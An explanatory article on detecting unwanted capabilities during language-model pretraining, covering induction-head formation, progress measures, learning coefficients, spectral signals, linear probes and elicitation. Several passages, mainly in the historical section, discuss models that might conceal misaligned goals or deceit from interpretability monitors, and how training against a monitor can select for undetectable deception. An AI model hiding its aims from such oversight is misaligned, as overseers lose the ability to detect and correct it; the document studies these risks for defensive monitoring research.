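# Intervening during pretraining when an unwanted capability begins to form

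## Pretraining, checkpoints and the idea of intervening early

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Intervening during pretraining means changing the process when evidence from inside the partly trained model shows that an unwanted capability has begun to form. The idea rests on the observation that, in small models, some abilities need internal mechanisms that form before the abilities appear in the model's output. A developer who spotted these mechanisms in time could change the training data, go back to an earlier copy of the model, or alter the training objective, instead of removing the finished ability afterwards. Most of the direct evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones and concerns a harmless ability, copying repeated text. Nobody yet knows how much of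 it applies to dangerous abilities in large models.

### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The loss measures how badly it does. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

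$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would have a loss of about 11.1 nats, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. After each batch of text, an algorithm called the optimiser works out how a small change in each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each of these updates is called a step.

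The loss falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. The model first learns which tokens are common, then which tend to follow which, then longer patterns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the same order in the model's representations, with surface features forming before abstract and semantic ones. The model acquires linguistic knowledge quickly and factual knowledge slowly.

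Developers save checkpoints during pretraining, partly so that they can recover from hardware failures. A checkpoint from which training can resume contains the weights, the optimiser's state and the run's position in the data. In the most common designs, the optimiser's state consists of two running averages for every weight. The saved position lets the resumed run continue without repeating or skipping text. The weights are enough for inspecting the model, but going back to change how training continues requires all three. A fresh optimiser would make different updates from the same weights, so differences from the original run might not be due to the intended change alone.

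How often a developer saves checkpoints also limits how much warning they can give, because a structure that begins and finishes forming between two saves gives none. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saved their small models every 50 steps, 200 times over about 10 billion tokens. For their larger models, up to 13 billion parameters (weights), they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each taken at roughly double the step number of the last. Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released for studies of training, provides 154 checkpoints per model size, from the random starting point to 300 billion tokens, for work such as *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026).

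### Two attention heads and a repeated pattern

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer each position in the text carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that stream and adds to it. Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The weight that position $t$ gives to an earlier position $s$ depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$:

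$$a_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the vectors, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then applies another linear map to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream at $t$.

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated patterns. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A appears again later, a model with this circuit predicts that B will come next.

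The circuit consists of two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends to A, one place back, and writes into B's residual stream that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second A. Its query encodes the current token, A, and matches the key at B's position, which encodes that A came before. The head therefore puts most of its attention on B. The value at that position encodes B's identity, so the head's output raises B's probability as the next token. The circuit doesn't depend on which tokens A and B are, so it works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

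A single head cannot perform induction alone, because its score for a position depends only on what that position's stream already contains, and without an earlier head the stream contains no information about the preceding token. Consistent with this, Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer transformers never form induction heads. They then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which supplies the missing information. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than deleting a head from a finished model, because it changes how the circuit forms. Deletion also confirms the dependence. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

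The usual measure of an induction head is the prefix-matching score. The researcher draws a block of $L$ random tokens, shows it to the model twice in a row, and records how much attention the head pays, during the second copy, to the token that followed the current one the first time:

$$\mathrm{PM}(h) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{t=L+1}^{2L-1} a^{h}_{t,\;t-L+1}$$

A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a hundred positions scores about 0.01. The tokens are random so that a head cannot score well by predicting a plausible word.

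The score measures only where the head attends. The definition in Olsson and colleagues also requires copying, which means the head must raise the probability of the token it attends to. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compared an ordinary model, in which 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8, with variants whose training discouraged copying. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in those variants lowered the probability of the correct token. An alarm based only on the attention pattern could therefore be triggered by heads that don't meet the definition.

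### Why a smooth loss can hide an abrupt ability

The loss is an average over every token, and most abilities affect very few of them. Suppose an ability affects one token in 100,000, and acquiring it cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.00003 nats, which is too small to see on a training curve, even if the model went from failure to success in an afternoon. A run contains many such events at different times, and their combined effect looks like steady progress.

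Induction heads are an exception, because repetition is everywhere in text. Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from earlier context by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. In models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the gap was below 0.15 nats early on, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. The change was much larger on individual tokens. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley".

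Some apparent jumps in capability are caused by the test, not the model. If an answer is ten tokens long and a test marks it correct only when every token is right, a rise in per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the pass rate from about 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases, but point to sharp changes in continuous measures and in internal representations, which a pass mark cannot produce. In what follows, emergence means the point in training at which a capability first passes a fixed behavioural test, so its timing depends partly on the choice of test.

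Early intervention is conceivable because the parts of a circuit need not form at the same time. A precursor is an internal structure that forms before a capability and that the capability depends on. The previous-token head is a precursor of induction. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, about ten times its starting level, while the best induction score was 0.019. At the next public checkpoint, the induction score was 0.93. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports the same previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512 in two of these models and 0.95 at step 1,000, with induction following between those steps. The order is clear, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show how long the gap lasted.

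Some important changes happen later in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo-2, through 45 checkpoints up to 3,859 billion tokens and counted the attention heads that fetch particular items from a long text. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, over halfway through, and then rose about 3.5-fold. A developer who checked only the first few per cent of the run would have missed this increase.

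### Where the proposal came from

The proposal to inspect a model during training and act on the findings predates the work on induction heads. In November 2019, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, his account of the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the internals of neural networks. Olah compared such study to a mulligan, a second try at a golf stroke, because developers could inspect a model before release and, if it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and train another. Ideally, they would audit the model throughout development, using tools that show what has changed between successive versions. The proposal assumed that the model was not trying to deceive the tools.

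In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger argued that developers who cannot see how training changes a model's internal structure have to get that structure right on the first try, and he doubted that people get much right on the first try. He used the term "training process transparency" for understanding when and why features emerge during training, and cited the induction result as the leading example. In its most ambitious form, it would let developers see misaligned goals develop. He thought this would be extremely hard with a model that actively conceals its aims, so he proposed checking for precursors, which are simpler things that the bad behaviour requires. One example is planning far ahead, since a model that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to behave well now for the sake of a later opportunity.

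Hubinger also pointed out that this approach works only if the precursor is necessary for the behaviour. If the behaviour can arise another way, the absence of the precursor proves little. In some models, for example, induction heads can form without previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. There, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the token after it. A monitor that watched only for previous-token heads would have missed these induction heads.

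Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, hoped to detect new structure in a network without knowing the circuit in advance. They started from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates learning to the geometry of the weights that achieve low loss. They conjectured that much of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions, which measurably change that geometry whatever is forming. Researchers who detected a transition would know when and where to look, and in the best case developers could prevent a dangerous capability such as deceptiveness from forming, or abort the run. The conjecture has some support. Barez and colleagues report that estimates of one geometric quantity, the local learning coefficient, change at the same points as known developmental events in transformers. However, researchers made those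 matches after training had finished, and a developer who detects an unidentified transition still has to find out whether what is forming is harmless, such as grammar, or dangerous.

Roger Dearnaley's *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (December 2023) sets out the most specific plan, which applies after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model on human feedback. Dearnaley reasoned that a model has already learned deceit from the millions of human examples in its pretraining text, and that if fine-tuning goes wrong, the model is much more likely to reuse those mechanisms than to develop new ones. He therefore proposed that developers locate the mechanisms in the frozen pretrained model, before fine-tuning could teach it to hide them, and then monitor their use in frequent snapshots during fine-tuning. Their use should fall. If it rises, developers should abandon the run, re-examine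 the training set-up and restart fine-tuning.

Dearnaley warned against using the reading to edit the model, since that might only teach it forms of deceit that the tools are worse at detecting. Olah's list of uses had included feeding such readings into the training objective, while acknowledging the risk that the model would merely come to look right. This disagreement matters for every intervention that acts on the same structure the alarm monitors. Restarting is safer, but a developer who keeps restarting until the alarm stays silent is also selecting for models that do not trigger it.

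### The task and its targets

Turned into a procedure, the proposal has four steps:

1. Choose a signal, ideally a precursor, and measure it at every checkpoint.
2. Calibrate an alarm: fix the threshold in advance and find out its lead time (the training steps or tokens between an alarm and the emergence it predicts) and its rate of false alarms, meaning alarms in runs where the capability never emerges.
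3. Intervene, by changing the data, by resuming from an earlier checkpoint under changed conditions (a rollback), or by adding a penalty on the structure to the loss.
4. Test whether the capability is gone, and whether further training brings it back.

Barez and colleagues describe a very similar loop and note that no published system runs it end to end at scale. Separate studies have demonstrated the individual steps. Calibration is easy to neglect because it needs training runs in which the capability cannot form, and nobody has another reason to train them. For induction, a one-layer transformer can serve this purpose. It can form a previous-token head, which is the precursor, but never an induction head, so any alarm the precursor triggers is a false alarm.

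The choice of target strongly affects all four steps. Most experiments target a circuit such as the induction circuit because its parts can be identified, it can be scored, and it forms at a fairly definite point in training. But such a circuit may do more than its definition suggests. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 that also attended to the corresponding words when a sentence reappeared in another language, so suppressing induction could damage translation.

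A body of knowledge, such as how to culture a dangerous pathogen, consists of many facts that a model learns over a long stretch of training. There may be no single moment at which to intervene, and the obvious thing to change is the training text that contains the facts. The experiments here are larger. Barez and colleagues describe models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered proxies for hazardous biological knowledge out of the training corpus.

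A behavioural tendency, such as deceit or flattery, is an inclination to use abilities a model already has in a particular way. A pretrained model can write a liar's dialogue because its training text contains many liars, and a developer could hardly prevent that without making the model worse at predicting people. Dearnaley argues that the dangerous change comes later, when fine-tuning turns an occasional imitation into a settled habit. If so, monitoring pretraining could show when a model became able to deceive, but not whether the finished model would do so.

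## Reading internal signs of a capability in checkpoints

A checkpoint contains all of a model's weights, so a developer can run any test or compute any quantity on it. Several kinds of quantity change before the model's behaviour does. To measure some of them, the developer must already know the exact circuit. Others require only labelled examples, and some require no knowledge of the capability at all. A signal is usable during a run only if it can be computed from the current checkpoint and earlier ones. Many published curves fail this condition, because the researchers chose which components to follow by looking at the finished model, or located a turning point using data from both before and after it. Such a curve shows that a trace existed, but not that someone watching the run would have recognised it.

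### Scoring attention heads

The most direct signal is a score for a known circuit, measured on every attention head at every checkpoint. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* applied such a score to three open models that use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters in total. The test batch held 2,000 sequences in which a random pair of tokens, A and B, appeared in filler text and A appeared again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times the baseline of attention spread evenly over other positions.

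Two-thirds of the heads that passed the screen in the finished model had already passed it within the first 0.3 to 2% of training. OLMo reached that point after 10 billion of its 3,048 billion tokens, and Pythia after 6 billion of 300 billion. The fraction is based on only three or four heads per finished circuit and one training run per model. OLMo's last head did not pass until the final checkpoint.

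A developer can run this screen during training, since it requires only the attention pattern to look for. But the two-thirds figure can be known only in hindsight. At 10 billion tokens nobody can tell which of the flagged heads will stay, and many do not. Of the heads in either the first set to pass the screen or the set that passed at the end, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

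Only some of these heads had stopped contributing to induction. In Pythia, switching off the heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy on the copying test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but had no measurable effect at the end. Those heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token of the text and do little else. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had instead begun attending from a token to its previous occurrence, which is another step in the same computation, and switching off one of them still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. A third OLMoE head never behaved like an induction head at any checkpoint, yet removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. The screen detects only one of the roles in the circuit, so a head can appear to have dropped out when the circuit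 still needs it.

A monitor therefore has to screen every head again at each checkpoint. A list of heads made when the monitor first detected signs of the capability would soon be out of date, and so would an intervention aimed at those heads.

The same reorganisation happens with grammar. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied subject–verb agreement, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the smaller models handled a median of 97% of the sentence pairs correctly. At that step, two attention heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000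 and at the end of training. The neurons that encoded the subject's number changed less. Of the 21 that accounted for half the effect in Pythia 1B at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end.

Yao and colleagues did not need to know the circuit in advance. They ranked neurons by how strongly each one pushed towards the correct verb, then tested groups of them by replacing their activity with its average. Their measure of how necessary a group $C$ is was

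$$\mathrm{Nec}(C)=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G},$$

where $G$ is the average log-ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb, and $G_{C\leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}$ is the same quantity after the replacement. This works only once the ability exists. A model that always picks the singular, as these did at step 512, has a $G$ near zero on a balanced set of sentences, and dividing by it gives nothing meaningful. The method can map a circuit after emergence but cannot warn of one.

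To get advance warning of a capability, a developer needs a precursor identified in earlier models. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* tested whether a precursor identified in one model family also works in another. It fixed its thresholds on Pythia and applied them unchanged to two generations of OLMo, which have different architectures and training data. The precursor was a previous-token head with a score of at least 0.10. The capability was copying, which counted as present once repetition lowered the loss on a random sequence by 2 nats. At 8 billion tokens, the first OLMo had a precursor score of 0.43 and a copying benefit of only 0.71 nats. At 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a precursor score of 0.22 and no copying benefit. Copying passed its threshold at 12 billion tokens in the first model and by 21 billion in the second. This test is close to real use because nothing in the rule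 came from the runs under test. Measuring how early and how reliably such a rule gives warning would require many more runs than public models provide.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Researchers can also derive the expected structure from theory. In dependency grammar, almost every word in a sentence depends on one other word. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" depends on "builds". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked how attention heads come to specialise in such relations in BERT, a model of roughly 110 million parameters that learns to fill in masked words. They used the best heads' attention to guess which word each word depends on. The attachment score is the percentage of these guesses that match human annotations of newspaper text. To measure behaviour, they used a benchmark of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical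 and one ungrammatical sentence.

In all three training runs, the attachment score rose abruptly and levelled off before the grammar benchmark began its sharp rise. Both rises happened during a single steep drop in the loss, between about step 20,000 and step 30,000. So the attachment score gave at most several thousand steps of warning. The loss curve showed just as early that something was changing, but the attachment score added information about what it was.

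The order of events is well supported, and suppressing the attention structure during training kept the grammar score from taking off. The method for dating the events, though, works only in hindsight. Chen and colleagues defined the onset of a change in a measure $f$ as

$$\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big],$$

the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply. The formula uses values after $t$, and finding the maximum means searching the whole run. A developer would have to substitute a fixed threshold. The rise was steep enough that many thresholds would probably have worked, but the level of the score is a poor guide to the level of ability. Across training runs with different random seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' capabilities.

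### Progress measures on toy tasks

The idea that a network can improve steadily while its loss stays flat became precise on tasks small enough for researchers to work out the solution themselves. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used the parity problem. The input is a string of $n$ random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of the values at $k$ secret positions:

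$$y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad |S|=k.$$

With 50 values and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets. A guess that gets two of the three positions right has zero correlation with the label, so partly correct guesses can't guide the search.

Nevertheless, many kinds of network solved small versions of the problem. Usually the error stayed near chance for a long time and then dropped quickly. Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly different at the secret positions from the start. Each step adds a little to the weights there, and the error falls only when those weights outgrow the rest. For one idealised architecture, they proved that the error is at least 49% for almost all of the time before the network converges. They also gave several reasons to reject the explanation that training moves the weights at random until they land on the answer. A random search is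 as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, so some runs should finish very early, but none of a million runs did. The time to a solution also depended mainly on the initial weights, and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

A measure of those weights would rise throughout the plateau. Someone who knew the secret positions could compute it directly. Someone who didn't might still notice a few weights growing larger than the rest, but only if they expected a solution that depends on just a few inputs.

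Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) derived their measures from a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking.

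By taking the finished network apart, they found that it represents numbers as angles. It converts $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines, combines them into the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to $a+b$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),\qquad k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}.$$

Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For other values of $c$, the five waves are out of phase and largely cancel. Removing these five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

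This gave two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything except the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting only those five, so it measures how well the network does without the general method. Both changed smoothly before the jump in accuracy, and they revealed three phases of training. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers as weight decay (a standard pressure towards smaller weights) removed them. Accuracy on new pairs jumped in the last phase, when the general method was already in place.

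The experiment is the clearest demonstration that a mechanism can be complete before it shows in a model's behaviour. But it is retrospective, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures are usually derived from finished networks. As with previous-token heads, a developer could use the finding on the next run, checking whether the embedding was concentrating on a few frequencies. To do this for a dangerous capability, somebody must first obtain a model that has it and work out how the model produces it.

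### The local learning coefficient

Other signals need no knowledge of a circuit. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the conjecture that new structure in a network changes the geometry of its loss. Their measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they occupy. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

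$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ and $m$ are constants of the minimum and $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

An example with two weights shows what the coefficient $\lambda$ means. If the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weight settings with loss within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and the second weight has no effect, they form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A lower coefficient means there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much, and in that sense the solution is simpler.

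Nobody can measure this volume directly for millions of weights. The estimate comes from noisy training steps that start at the checkpoint $w^*$ and stay tethered to it, which record how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\big).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. In effect, the method perturbs the weights and measures how much the loss rises. It requires the weights, some training data and extra computation at every checkpoint. In theory it applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a partly trained model has not reached, but Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training by keeping the sampled weights close enough to the checkpoint's weights.

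They tracked a two-layer language model of about 3 million parameters and split its training into stages wherever the estimated coefficient levelled off. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common short phrases. Previous-token heads developed in the next stage, up to step 8,500, and induction heads developed between then and step 17,000. They found no notable change in the fifth stage. The stage boundaries therefore matched the formation of the induction circuit quite well, even though the calculation that produced them used no information about induction.

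The signal has several weaknesses as a warning. The coefficient fell while previous-token heads developed and rose during other stages, and Hoogland and colleagues could not fully explain the fall, so the direction of a change does not identify what is forming. They located the boundaries between stages by smoothing the curve and finding where its slope was close to zero. A developer could watch for the end of a plateau, but that is a different test from the one Hoogland and colleagues ran.

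They also expect only large changes to show up. The estimate comes from the average loss, so, like the loss curve, it would miss an ability that affects one token in 100,000. Later work gets finer detail by measuring the coefficient on selected data or on parts of the network. Choosing data about pathogens, for example, would make the signal more sensitive to that subject, but the developer would again be looking for something specific.

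The earliest trace of induction in this model appeared during the second stage, when the heads that would later form the circuit began writing to and reading from shared directions in the residual stream. This happened before their attention patterns or the model's output had changed measurably. But the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

### Spectral indicators

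Spectral indicators are calculated from the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix produced by training, such as a weight matrix or a record of recent updates. The reasoning is that these values fall within a predictable range for a large random matrix, and learning adds a few strong directions whose values exceed that range.

Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, worked this out for a model simple enough to solve exactly. A random matrix learns to imitate a target matrix that has a single meaningful direction. With step size $\eta$ below 1, each step shrinks the random part by a factor of $1-\eta$ and adds some of the target. If $\sigma$ is the initial scale of the random weights and $r$ the ratio of rows to columns, their threshold equation rearranges to

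$$(1-\eta)^{-t}>1+\sigma r^{1/4}.$$

At the first step $t$ that satisfies this, one eigenvalue suddenly separates from the random bulk. For a square matrix with $\sigma=1$ and a step size of 0.01, this happens at step 69. By then the distance to the target has halved and the loss has fallen to a quarter of its initial value, so the separation does not come early. It does show the direction the model has learned, which the loss curve does not, and a researcher could then examine that direction.

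The experimental results on timing are more encouraging. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) took the last ten to thirty weight updates, $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_W$, and computed the small matrix of their inner products, $G_{ij}=\delta_i\cdot\delta_j$. Its eigenvalues show how many directions dominate recent training, usually two or three. The indicator is the gap between the eigenvalues of the dominant directions and the next eigenvalue. In models of 150,000 to 124 million parameters, changes in this gap preceded every case of grokking that Xu observed (24 of 24 runs with weight decay, one of 24 without). The calculation uses only past updates, so it could run during training, though it requires storing these updates, each as large as the model.

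An alarm must go off before every event and stay quiet when no event follows. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* describes a spectral probe that failed the second requirement. In its first validation on grokking runs, the probe gave 34,200 steps of warning. In a confirmation test with criteria fixed in advance, it raised alarms on runs that never generalised. It had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to the training set-up. According to the same paper, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer found spectral precursors of transitions in four settings but did not report a lead time or a false-alarm rate.

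*Feature Lottery?* (2026) shows a related ambiguity in an image model. An indicator like the one it tested may detect only that training has changed course. The indicator jumped within one batch after the experimenters removed a component that stabilizes training. It also moved early when they used very small batches, and in that case the model later sorted images into groups better than before. The experimenters ran each condition once and chose the thresholds used to calculate the lead times after seeing the results.

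The three billion-parameter models offer a signal that at least points to a component. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* computed the participation ratio of each head's output over the test batch,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the output. It is roughly the number of independent directions in which the head writes. In Pythia 1B's strongest induction head it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's induction score was then still below the baseline, and it passed the screen only at 6.3 billion tokens. All ten induction heads examined across the three models had a raised ratio at or before the checkpoint where they passed. But these were ten heads chosen from finished models. The ratio also rises in heads that take on other roles, and ranking heads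 by it put attention sinks and general-purpose heads ahead of the induction circuit. It shows that a head is specialising without showing in what.

### Linear probes and the problem of word cues

Most capabilities of concern have no known circuit, and for these a developer may turn to a linear probe. The developer collects two sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, and records the model's internal activations on each. In the simplest version, the probe is the direction from the average activation of one set to the average of the other:

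$$d=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

A new text gets a high score if its activation lies far along $d$. Probes are usually judged by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. This probability is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe. Since the method needs only labelled examples and one checkpoint, it is easy to run during training.

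Probe results are also easy to misread. In OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, probes separated seven kinds of harmful request from ordinary instructions almost perfectly at initialisation, when the weights were random. A random network still gives every token its own vector, and those vectors pass into the activations. If one set of prompts contains words that the other lacks, their average activations differ, and the probe picks up that difference in vocabulary.

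Rewording the test requests lowered the early scores in some categories from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but scores for requests about violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The probe showed the expected pattern, starting near chance and improving during training, only when each harmful request was paired with a harmless one of the same structure. Paraphrasing only the harmless requests, which changed their sentence structure, brought the high early scores back. So differences in sentence structure, like differences in vocabulary, can inflate a probe's scores.

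A developer who started monitoring OLMo 3 at a later checkpoint, without these controls, could have concluded that the model had just acquired a concept of harm. Testing the probe on the untrained checkpoint is an easy way to guard against this mistake, because its score there cannot reflect anything the model has learned. A second check is to add the direction to the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Directions from the earliest OLMo 3 checkpoints tended to make the finished model's output incoherent, and even after rescaling they did not reliably control its refusals. Those from about step 100,000 onwards had a modest, predictable effect. Passing both checks shows only that the model represents harmfulness, which it needs both to refuse harmful requests and to carry them out.

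### One internal state, opposite effects

Even a signal with a proven causal effect can change its meaning as training continues. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied unfinished sentences in which one of two names appears twice. For example, if a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and ends with "John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models did worse than chance at choosing between the two names. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly only 32% of the time, even though its general loss was falling steadily. The same dip appeared in nine more runs at this size with different seeds, data orders or initial weights.

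They tested what the model's internal state at the second "John" contributed by replacing it with the state from a sentence that had another name there. They measured the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one. At step 2,000, the replacement raised this difference from −0.75 to +0.20. In the finished model, it lowered the difference from +3.79 to −0.33. A random vector of the same length had nearly the same effect at both checkpoints, so the effect came from losing the original state rather than from the name that replaced it.

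The reversal comes from two mechanisms that develop at different times. Early in training, a group of heads copies the repeated name to the output. The head that later suppresses that name directs less than 1% of its attention to the second mention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this head's final weights into the early model, the model's score moved 35% of the way to its final value. The score moved 68% of the way in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

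A probe that detected the repeated name in this state would not reveal the reversal, because it measures whether information is present, not how later layers use it. A developer who ran a causal test only at step 2,000 would conclude that the state worked against the correct answer. If the correct answer were the unwanted capability, the developer might leave the state alone, although the capability depends on it by the end of training. Causal tests therefore need repeating at later checkpoints, in other models as well as Pythia. In OLMo-1B, the same kind of replacement raised the score by 0.04 early in training and lowered it by 5.1 at the end.

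## Drawing out a capability that a checkpoint does not yet show

A checkpoint can fail an ordinary test for a capability and pass a more thorough one. It might succeed once in 300 attempts, or after a change to its input, or after training on a few hundred examples. Researchers call drawing out an ability that a model has but does not show by default elicitation. Any claim that an internal signal came before the behaviour depends on how thoroughly the behaviour was tested. More thorough tests can also give warning without anyone knowing the circuit. However, the most powerful elicitation methods involve training the model, which can also teach it something new.

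### Jumps that come from the scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined emergent abilities as those that small models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody can predict them just by extrapolating from the small models. They were comparing models of different sizes, but the same problem arises with successive checkpoints of one run. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting an answer of $L$ tokens entirely right is

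$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^{L}.$$

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and per-token accuracy rises by five percentage points from each checkpoint to the next:

| Checkpoint | Per-token accuracy | Average wrong tokens | Exact-match rate | Chance of no passes in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 5 | 0.3% | 73% |
| 2 | 80% | 4 | 1.2% | 31% |
| 3 | 85% | 3 | 3.9% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 2 | 12.2% | below 0.001% |
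| 5 | 95% | 1 | 35.8% | below 0.001% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one from each checkpoint to the next, but the exact-match rate rises by less than one percentage point over the first interval and by about 24 over the last. A test of only 100 questions makes the jump look even sharper, because the model will probably pass none of them at the first checkpoint.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family, whose models range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had marked as emergent appeared under one of two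 all-or-nothing scores: exact match, or a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the correct option is the most probable.

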